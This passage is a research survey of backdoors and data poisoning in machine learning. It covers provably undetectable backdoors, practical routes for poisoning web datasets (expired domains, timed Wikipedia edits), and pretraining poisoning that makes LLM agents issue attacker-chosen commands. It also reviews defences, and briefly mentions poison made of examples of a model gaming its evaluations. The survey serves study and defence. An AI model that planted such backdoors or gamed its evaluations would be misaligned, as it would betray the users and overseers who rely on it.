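The proof of undetectability is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient test could recognise backdoored networks. Anyone could then take a batch of numbers, train a network with them and run the test to learn whether the numbers were noise or fitted a secret pattern. Earlier work had shown that telling noise from such a pattern is at least as hard as certain lattice problems, which involve finding short vectors in a high-dimensional grid. Cryptographers assume that even quantum computers can't solve these problems efficiently.

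A second construction covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Their random weights vary slightly more in one secret direction. The proof assumes that it is hard to find a group of mutually connected points hidden in a large random graph.

In the cosine network, the attacker's secret key is easily exposed. The key is the difference between an application and its altered version, so anyone who has both can alter other applications.

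### The consequence for certifying robustness

Suppose someone invents a training procedure whose classifiers have no adversarial examples within some budget. If the budget is large enough to fit a signature, the black-box construction turns such a classifier into one with an adversarial example at every input. No efficient test that only queries the classifiers can tell them apart. If the procedure also has a white-box undetectable backdoor, reading the weights doesn't help to distinguish them either.

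This limits what certification can achieve. A sound certifier never certifies a prediction that an attack within the budget can change, so it certifies none of the backdoored model's predictions. If it often certified the honest model's predictions, its output could be used to tell the two models apart. An efficient certifier must therefore fail to certify nearly all of the honest model's predictions too, even though that model is perfectly robust. Randomized smoothing avoids this problem because it certifies a new classifier, which the client makes by adding noise, instead of the one the trainer delivered.

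When testers can read the weights, the argument still lacks an example of a robust training procedure with such a backdoor. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that someone without the key can efficiently outdo the attacker who holds it on the cosine network. That efficient attack must also work on the honest network, or it would serve as a test for the backdoor, so the honest network was already not robust.

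### What the attacker must control

These attackers control the training and plant their backdoors through the random numbers or the weights, so Kaneko's theorem about triggers planted through poisoned labels doesn't cover them. An attacker who can only poison labels, such as someone who posts poisoned examples on the web, can't count on cryptography to hide the trigger rule. In Kaneko's tests, such an attacker couldn't plant the rule when recovering the secret key meant solving a cryptographic problem.

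The two white-box constructions also require first-layer weights that stay random, but engineers normally train every layer. Goldwasser's team left open whether these backdoors would survive further training. All the proofs rely on unproven hardness assumptions, though encryption relies on many of the same ones. The proofs also describe what happens as the key grows, so they don't establish how long a test would take on a network of a particular size.

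### Extensions to deeper networks

Later researchers extended white-box undetectability to a broad class of neural networks and language models using indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from. Bogdanov and colleagues point out that this obfuscation is far too slow for practical use and that even the models without backdoors in this work contain scrambled programs, so the result doesn't apply to ordinary networks. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) describes another method, which builds cryptographic functions into the weights of a language model. No efficient search can find an input that triggers the backdoor, but the method does not achieve full white-box undetectability.

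Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, developed a more practical attack on pretrained image classifiers. It hides a faint pattern in the last layers under random noise. On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the attacker's label at least 93% of the time in all three architectures tested. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If half of the models had backdoors, the detectors would be right about 56% of the time.

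The proof compares the backdoored network with a copy of the original that has only the noise added. It doesn't show that the backdoored network resembles a freshly trained one, so a client might still notice the noise added to the weights. The attack also lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points, and a client who knew the original's accuracy could notice the larger losses.

Bogdanov and colleagues prove that a different kind of backdoor is undetectable even to testers with unlimited computing power. It lets the trainer change an input substantially while the network's output barely changes. In a small demonstration, the network treated a picture of an ankle boot and a heavily altered version of it as more alike than pictures of two ordinary boots. The first layer must be a random matrix that compresses n input values into m numbers, and the later layers must neither magnify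 nor shrink differences too much.

Honestly trained networks of this kind already contain such pairs of inputs, but nobody can find them efficiently. Finding one by exhaustive search therefore doesn't prove that anyone planted it. A dishonest trainer picks a secret change first and then draws a matrix that nearly cancels it. The guarantee is imperfect because a tester can gain an advantage of order √(m/n), which is about 10% for a hundredfold compression, ignoring constants and logarithms.

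### Verifying the training

If the bank can't recognise a backdoor in the finished model, it can try to prevent one by requiring a cryptographic proof that the company ran an agreed training algorithm on agreed data. A company using the white-box constructions would still pass this check, because it would follow the algorithm exactly and tamper only with the random numbers.

The proof therefore also has to cover the random numbers. The bank can supply them, the company can prove that it drew them properly, or several servers can generate them together, which works as long as at least one server is honest. Producing such a proof takes the company considerably more work than training alone. The bank also has to know which algorithm it wants, and a bank that hires the company for its expertise has no agreed procedure to check against.

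### Retraining and adding noise

The bank could also train the delivered model a little further to try to disrupt the backdoor. Goldwasser's team show that this can fail completely. For networks whose units output only 0 or 1, an attacker can run three copies side by side and take a majority vote. A slight change to any one weight affects at most one copy, and the other two outvote it. The gradient is therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves the network unchanged. Anyone who read the weights would notice three identical copies, so this method suits an attacker whose client won't inspect them.

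Randomized smoothing averages a model's outputs over noisy copies of each input, which neutralises changes that are small compared with the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this for models that output a score within a fixed range, even if the trainer cannot be trusted. The averaged score also stays accurate if the true scores vary smoothly. But an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can design a backdoor that uses larger changes, and noise strong enough to neutralise those may make the classifier useless.

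Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) add a second objection in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*. A dishonest trainer can favour one applicant by making the model give the wrong answer throughout the region around that person's application. All the noisy copies of the application fall inside this region, and the region is too small to affect the model's overall accuracy.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

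The same paper proposes querying the model on inputs far from the suspicious one. It compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs whether or not anyone can see them. The idea comes from a 1980s method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds numbers modulo 100 but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add 20 and 30, a user can pick a random number, such as 57, and have the program compute 20 + 57, which is 77, and 30 − 57, which is 73 modulo 100. The program then adds 77 and 73 to get 50. All three answers are right more than half the time, so repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common result gives the correct sum almost every time.

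A similar method works for a model that should compute a linear function, such as a credit score that is a weighted sum of n measurements. To score one application, the defender draws two random points on a line through it, runs the model on both and extrapolates from their scores to the application's. Each point on its own looks like a typical input, so a model that is accurate on average will probably score it correctly. The defender repeats this and takes the median of the results.

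The number of questions doesn't depend on n, whereas learning the function from scratch takes at least on the order of n examples. But extending the line magnifies small errors. With 100 measurements, the basic guarantee of a score within 1 point requires a model that is usually accurate to within 0.0005 points. Goldwasser and colleagues also have methods for polynomials and shallow decision trees.

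All these methods assume that the inputs are spread evenly over a known region and that the true answers follow a simple kind of rule. Some such assumption is necessary. Removing a backdoor is worthwhile only if it takes less work than training a new model. A method that did this for every data distribution would also work when the supplied model was perfectly correct. By querying that model, it would learn faster than a learner can from random examples. A 2009 theorem rules out any such general advantage beyond constant factors.

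### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender may not need to repair the model if they can recognise a triggered input when someone submits it. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. The attacker chooses a function, a trigger input is drawn at random, and the attacker then changes the function's answer on the trigger and on at most a share ε of all inputs. (This ε is not the perturbation budget.) The defender sees either the original function with a random input or the changed function with the trigger, and has to say which.

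The random choice of trigger is essential, because an attacker who could choose it freely could make the two cases look alike. This assumption makes the bank's task easier than it would be in practice, because a dishonest supplier would choose which applications to favour.

A defender with unlimited computing power has a chance of error of order ε × d, where d is the VC dimension of the collection of functions. The defender trains many rules on small samples of the function's answers and lets them vote on the suspicious input, as in Hanneke and colleagues' defence against targeted poisoning. For d = 100 and ε = 0.001%, the proof gives a success rate of about 98.5%.

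Efficient defenders can succeed whenever the functions are efficiently learnable. But Christiano and colleagues prove that for general programs of moderate size, no efficient defender does noticeably better than a coin toss, even if the attacker changes the answer on only one input. The proof assumes one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation. Large enough neural networks can represent such programs, though an obfuscated program may not resemble anything ordinary training produces.

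Some functions are easier to defend than to learn. A decision tree asks yes-or-no questions about an input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the output. Suppose a tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the answer to every question is equally likely to be yes or no. At most 0.1% of inputs reach a leaf 20 or more questions deep, because each such leaf receives no more than one input in a million. If the attacker may change the tree's output on at most one input in a trillion (2⁴⁰), the depths of the leaves that the trigger reaches in the original and altered trees must add up to at least 40. The original leaf is almost certainly less than 20 deep, so the new one must be more than 20 deep. The defender can therefore reject any input that needs 20 or more questions, and this check takes no longer than classifying the input.

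## Poisoning and its defences in practice

A company that trains a model for a client can hide a backdoor in the weights, but most attackers can only leave material where they expect a model's builders to collect it. As late as 2023, researchers knew of no real attack on a dataset gathered from the web, possibly because nobody had explained how an outsider could ensure that poisoned data got into one. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) found two ways to do this and estimated how much data each could poison.

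### Getting poison into web datasets

The publishers of large image collections such as LAION-400M usually distribute a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures. When the domain name in an address expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures there. Carlini and colleagues calculated that an attacker could have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or of a similar collection, COYO-700M, for $60. They bought some expired domains themselves, served no pictures from them, and counted the requests. Over six months, they recorded more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

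Some attacks work with less than 0.01% of the data poisoned. The researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in a private copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen picture the label the attacker wanted in 60% of trials. A similar attack made a safety filter flag a chosen picture as unsuitable in over 90% of trials.

Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia within minutes, but training sets use snapshots of the whole encyclopedia, which can save a bad edit before anyone undoes it. The snapshot program read articles in a predictable order, so an attacker could edit a page just before the program reached it. From records of past edits, Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles this way, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They acknowledged that bans and limits on rapid editing would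 probably keep a real attacker well below these figures.

They also looked for domains that had changed owners and now served different pictures. They found one in a collection of 3.3 million images, which belonged to a domain reseller and showed advertisements, and none in LAION-400M. The study therefore showed that outsiders could poison these datasets, but not that anyone had.

### How many documents a language model needs

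Researchers used to measure the poison in a language model's training data as a percentage. By that measure large models seem safer, because 0.1% of an enormous collection of text is more than most attackers could write. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through each training set to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase.

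To detect gibberish, the researchers measured perplexity, which is high when the words in a text are improbable. An increase of 50 noticeably lowers the quality of the text. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger phrase raised perplexity by more than 200 in models of every size, while output without the phrase stayed normal. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which was 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

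The number of poisoned documents may matter more than their share because clean text never contains the trigger, so adding more of it provides no evidence against the planted rule. SpamBayes's formula has the same property, since a word that appears only in spam has a raw score of 1 however much legitimate mail is in the training data. The worst-case theorems about a corrupted share η concern errors on ordinary inputs, where clean examples do provide evidence against false ones.

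Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an existing model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed the attack's success. The order of the data can matter, though. In another experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text alone slowly weakened the effect.

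Producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour, which the team chose partly because it is easy to measure. They did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Anthropic wrote that it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also thinks poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the poisoned documents before the defender inspects the data and the model. It added that attackers' main difficulty had been getting any documents into a training set, rather than getting in enough of them.

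### A backdoor that survives clean post-training

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more harmful behaviour and included post-training. They trained models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned, and then used clean data to turn them into agents that operate a computer by typing commands. The backdoor made an agent issue a command the attacker chose. The table shows how often the agent issued that command at least once in 32 attempts at the same request.

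| Trigger | 0.6 billion parameters | 1.7 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary file path in the user's request | 13.1% | 51.9% | 92.7% |
| A rare string in other text the agent reads | 2.1% | 4.0% | 10.5% |

Without a trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. The poisoned models also did as well as clean ones on tests of general ability, so such tests would not reveal the backdoor. Models of all three sizes trained on the same amount of text and poison, so the increase from left to right comes from model size.

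This attack needed far more poison than the one that produced gibberish. The 0.1% share was about 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number in the 2025 result, the rare string worked on only 1.4% of requests, compared with 20.0% for the same kind of model with all 500,000. The lower figure comes from a single training run, but it suggests that the number of documents needed depends on what the attacker wants the model to do, and that 250 is not a general threshold. The largest model in the study is also tiny by current standards, so the trend with size is a reason for concern about leading models but doesn't show how vulnerable they are.

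### When clean data strengthens the poison

In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found cases in which adding clean data makes poison work instead of diluting it. They told a language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A copy of the model trained on these lists alone never answered in German. When the researchers added to the training data 100,000 clean lists that the original model had written for other users, the trained copy answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none that did not.

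They explain this with a regression model. In the poisoned lists, the task of writing numbers always appears together with the name, so the data cannot show which of the two goes with German. Suppose the task has a strength of 3 in each example and the name a strength of 1, and training looks for the smallest weights that satisfy

3 × (task weight) + 1 × (name weight) = 1

where 1 stands for the German habit. The answer is 0.3 for the task and 0.1 for the name, so a question that mentions Michael but has nothing to do with numbers produces only a tenth of the habit. Clean lists have the task without the name or the habit. They force the task weight to 0, and the name weight has to rise to 1.

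Adding clean data also strengthened poisoning in tests that did not use number lists. In one, researchers trained a small classifier on mislabelled handwritten digits with a white patch in the corner. When they added correctly labelled digits without the patch to the training data, the share of other patched digits that received the attacker's label rose from 9.8% to 60.5%. In another test, the poison was examples of a model gaming its evaluations, along with a prompt that asked for this. Mixing in clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers under that prompt from 6.7% to 15.7%.

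Clarke and colleagues found that a minimum amount of poison is still needed, and that one model trained on enough poisoned lists learned German without any clean data. But a defender who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone may find it harmless, then add it to the kind of data that activates it.

### Targets that are hard to poison

Attacks on a single chosen input are less reliable than their average success suggests. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2026, first released in September 2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues tried to get each of 100 CIFAR-10 photographs of planes classified as each of the nine other classes. The attacker could make imperceptible changes to 1% of the training images but could not alter their labels. The researchers repeated each of the 900 attacks eight times.

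On average, the attacks succeeded 78.94% of the time. More than half of them (58.67%) worked in every trial, but 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time. Xu and colleagues could partly predict which photographs would resist. They trained M networks on clean data for N passes each, and scored every photograph by

(number of times a network labelled it correctly) / (M × N)

A photograph scores near 1 if networks learn to classify it correctly early and do so consistently. Attacks on low-scoring photographs succeeded 93.83% of the time, while attacks on high-scoring ones succeeded as little as 47.28% of the time for some target classes. The attacker had the advantage of knowing the training data, the network's architecture and the training method. Earlier work found that success rates drop severely when attackers have to develop their attacks on a substitute network.

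Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should judge an attack by the hardest targets. That makes sense if the attacker needs one particular input, such as a competitor's bid. But an attacker who can choose among many inputs will pick an easy one, so for a defender the 58.67% matters more than the average. Defenders can also use the score to find which inputs need extra protection before an attack.

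### Controlling the sources

The most direct defence is to check that training data comes from the right source and has not been altered on the way. For image collections, Carlini and colleagues recommended cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same code. The publisher computes a hash for each picture when first collecting it and adds the hash to the dataset's list. Users hash each picture they download and discard it if the codes differ. Six of the datasets in the study adopted this defence.

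Checking each picture against its original hash stops an attacker who buys an expired domain, but it also rejects harmless changes. Of 3.3 million pictures that a dataset had listed in 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million of those still matched their hash. Websites had resized or re-encoded many of the pictures that no longer matched. A looser comparison would accept such changes, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to pass it. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the publisher saw, so the defence assumes that the original was not poisoned.

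Carlini and colleagues suggested that the program that takes snapshots of Wikipedia read the articles in random order over 24 hours. They estimated that vandalism lasts 2.5 hours on average, so a malicious edit made too early would usually be removed before the program reached it. This would protect about 89.5% of articles. Holding each snapshot for a day and applying moderators' corrections would catch more bad edits, because volunteers reverse about 50% of them within five minutes and 90% within a day. Both measures assume that moderators can recognise a malicious edit, which is doubtful if it looks sensible to people and affects only models.

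General crawls of the web have neither a trusted original nor moderators. A builder could accept a claim or a caption only if it appears on many unrelated sites. This rule would force an attacker to control more sites, but it would also remove honest information that appears in only one place. According to Hu and colleagues, Graf and colleagues found in 2026 that planted content can get into realistic web-crawl pipelines.

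### Filtering suspicious examples

A defender can try to find poison that has already entered the data. A typical outlier filter uses a trained network to turn each example into a list of numbers, then removes the examples whose numbers are farthest from those of others with the same label. This assumes that the network produces unusual numbers for poisoned examples. *Phantom Transfer* showed that a similar assumption can fail for text, using poisoned examples that filters could hardly distinguish from clean ones. Hu and colleagues' most effective poison also read like ordinary technical writing.

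Scale also makes it hard to filter training data for language models. Suppose a filter removes 90% of poisoned documents. If an attacker publishes 250, 25 remain, which is probably too few for the gibberish attack, but an attacker who publishes 2,500 still gets 250 through. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on 260 billion tokens. If its documents averaged 1,000 tokens, a filter that wrongly flagged 1% of clean documents would discard 2.6 million of them to catch a few hundred poisoned ones.

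*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) groups image filters by what the defender must already know. Some filters assume that all labels are correct and remove an image if most of its nearest neighbours have a different label. They suit attacks that leave labels correct but don't help when labels are false. Outlier filters don't assume the labels are correct, but they tend to discard a lot of clean data. A third group compares the data with reference images that someone has verified as clean, and published methods need between 100 and 10,000 of these images.

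A clean reference set is hard to get. In an earlier study that Han and colleagues cite, 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of poisoned images whose labels were correct. The same study found that five defences that rely on a reference set failed when less than 1% of it was poisoned. One of them did worse than guessing with a single poisoned image in a set of 100.

SAGE therefore uses a small set in which experts have marked some examples as clean and others as poisoned. It first trains a network on a separate image collection to place similar pictures close together. To judge a new training image, it averages the experts' verdicts (0 for clean, 1 for poisoned), and gives each verified example a weight of

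exp(τ × similarity)

where τ is a number learned in advance. If τ is 10 and an image has a similarity of 0.9 to one verified poison and 0.6 to one verified clean example, the poison counts about 20 times as much, and the score is 0.95. The method fits nothing to the verified set, so it can't overfit to a handful of examples.

On CIFAR-10, SAGE detected at least 480 of 500 poisoned images in every test of attacks without a trigger, and discarded less than 2% of the training data. After this filtering, the attacks succeeded at most 5% of the time. Han and colleagues also report that SAGE suppressed backdoor attacks. The only other defence with clearly lower attack success removed so much data that the final model's accuracy fell below 50%.

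SAGE makes good use of an investigation's findings, but the investigation must come first, so the defender must already know that an attack is under way and have caught some of the poison. Verified examples from one attack may also be of little use against a second attacker who uses another method.

### Means, medians and regression

Another approach is to leave the poisoned data in and use calculations that a few bad values can't influence much. Suppose nine sensors report temperatures of 18, 19, 19, 20, 20, 20, 21, 21 and 22 degrees. Both the mean and the median (the middle value) are 20. An attacker who controls one sensor can move the mean as far as they like. If they change the last reading to 200, the mean rises to 39.8 but the median stays at 20.

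An attacker can shift the median too. Replacing the four lowest readings with 200 raises the median to 22, the highest honest value. Replacing them with 22 has the same effect, and no reading looks wrong. If five of the nine readings are replaced with 200, the median becomes 200. The median therefore limits the damage only when most readings are honest, and even then it doesn't prevent it.

Small shifts add up when the data has many dimensions. If an attacker adds very high values to bell-curve data until they make up 10% of it, the median moves by about 0.14 standard deviations. For colour images with 3,072 brightness values each, the attacker can move the median of every value by that amount at once. The straight-line distance between the true and the corrupted centre is 0.14 × √3072, or about 7.7 standard deviations. More sophisticated methods reduce how much this error grows with the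 number of dimensions, but they need assumptions about the shape of the clean data.

Such assumptions can fail in regression, which predicts a number instead of a label. A defence called TRIM fits a model, keeps the training points with the smallest errors, refits the model to those, and repeats. It removes extreme values well. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) designed an attacker who tries to increase the model's error while keeping each poisoned point inconspicuous. Each point does less harm, so the attacker uses more of them. Poisoning many points is realistic for industrial sensors, since someone who can break into one device can often break into many of the same make.

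The attacker didn't know which defence the victim used, yet the attack got past the leading ones. In some cases, the defended model did worse than one with no defence. A likely reason is that the filter removes unusual but honest points and keeps the poison, which fits the model it has already distorted. Most of these defences also require an estimate of the fraction of the data that is poisoned. A defender who guesses 10% when none is poisoned throws away a tenth of the honest data, including the rare cases that are most useful for training.

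Carnerero-Cano and colleagues propose BayesClean, a defence that uses a model that estimates the uncertainty of each of its predictions. It rejects a point based on where the point lies within that uncertainty, so the defender doesn't have to guess how many points are poisoned. BayesClean improves on earlier defences when the attack is stealthy and there are many poisoned points, but it relies on the uncertainty estimates being sound.

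### Certified voting

None of these filters can promise that a particular prediction is safe. A vote among models trained on separate groups of data, like the one that Hanneke and colleagues analysed, can do so. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, apply the idea to neural networks, whatever the poisoned examples look like:

1. Apply a fixed rule to each training example to assign it to one of k parts. For images, the rule can add up the pixel values and use the remainder after dividing by k.
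2. Train one network on each part, always in the same way, so that the same examples produce the same network.
3. To classify a new input, let all k networks vote and return the most common label.

The rule in the first step depends only on the example itself, so inserting or deleting one example changes only one part, and therefore at most one network's vote.

Suppose 250 networks vote on a photograph, with 150 for "dog", 60 for "cat" and the rest for other labels. A network that switches from "dog" to "cat" reduces the lead of 90 by two. After 45 insertions or deletions, the worst possible result is a tie at 105 each. The method breaks ties in favour of the label that comes first in a fixed list. If "dog" comes first, the prediction withstands 45 changes. If "cat" comes first, a tie is a loss, so the guarantee covers only 44. In general, it covers

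(votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2

changes, rounded down, where t is 1 if the runner-up comes first in the list and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, because the altered version may land in a different part. The lead of 90 therefore protects against 22 altered examples.

A large guarantee requires many networks, which leaves each with little training data. The last column of the table shows how many insertions or deletions the method could withstand on at least half of the test images while still labelling them correctly.

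| Images | Parts | Images per part | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 50 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 20 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 1,000 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 200 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 50 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none |

A network can learn handwritten digits from a few dozen examples, but photographs require more. A single network trained on all of CIFAR-10 gets about 95% right, and even the version with 50 parts is about 25 percentage points less accurate. That version withstands nine changes to a set of 50,000 images, whereas the attacks that Xu and colleagues studied altered 500. With 250 parts, the networks were so inaccurate that their votes were spread across more classes, and the guarantee covered fewer changes.

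Accuracy falls most on rare cases. Suppose 100 of the training photographs show an unusual breed of dog. If they are spread at random over 50 parts, about 87% of the networks train on at least one of them. With 250 parts, only about 33% do, and the rest vote on the breed without having trained on it. Some of this loss is inherent in the guarantee, because if no 45 inserted examples can change a prediction, then 45 legitimate examples of something new can't correct it either.

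The loss of accuracy is much smaller if the defender can trust the images and doubts only the labels. Each network can then learn what pictures look like from all the images and use only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, Levine and Feizi reached 89.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 this way, and their predictions for half of the test images withstood 392 false training labels.

Later variants train on overlapping or randomly drawn subsets. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that such votes also protect against backdoors, assuming that the trigger doesn't fool networks trained on clean data. The defence is hard to apply to large language models. Withstanding 250 inserted documents requires a lead of 500 votes, and therefore at least 500 models. If they shared the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model in the 2025 study,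 each would get 520 million. That is enough to train a model of 26 million parameters by the study's rule of 20 tokens per parameter, or one five-hundredth of the original size.

### The price of a less sensitive model

A defender can also train on all the data and make the model less sensitive to small patterns. Granziol (2026), in *Safety-Efficacy Trade Off*, studies this in kernel regression, which approximates very wide neural networks. He considers m poisoned examples that are nearly identical and carry a false label. If the model treats them and the triggered input as almost the same (a similarity of 1), they move its output towards the false label by a fraction

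m / (c + m)

where c depends on the size of the training set and on how strongly training penalises complicated solutions. For c = 100, ten poisoned examples move the output 9% of the way and 100 move it halfway.

Some detectors look for inputs around which the loss changes unusually steeply. Granziol proves that this steepness fades as the triggered input gets closer to the poisoned examples, while the attack keeps its strength, so these detectors can miss it.

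His defence penalises steepness everywhere. Training minimises

average loss + (κ/2) × average squared steepness of the loss

where steepness means how fast the loss changes as the input changes, and κ sets the strength of the penalty. A larger κ weakens the poison. Granziol also proves that it always leaves the model less able to fit its training data, honest examples included. In his tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, raising κ made attacks less successful and always lowered accuracy on clean images. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images helped a good deal when he combined it with the penalty, but not by itself.

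The trade-off resembles the one in adversarial training, which penalises nearly the same quantity when changes are small. Granziol calls the trade-off unavoidable, which is true for this penalty, but the proof doesn't cover defences that use outside information. Checking hashes, for example, removes some pictures from a dataset but doesn't limit what a model can learn from the rest.
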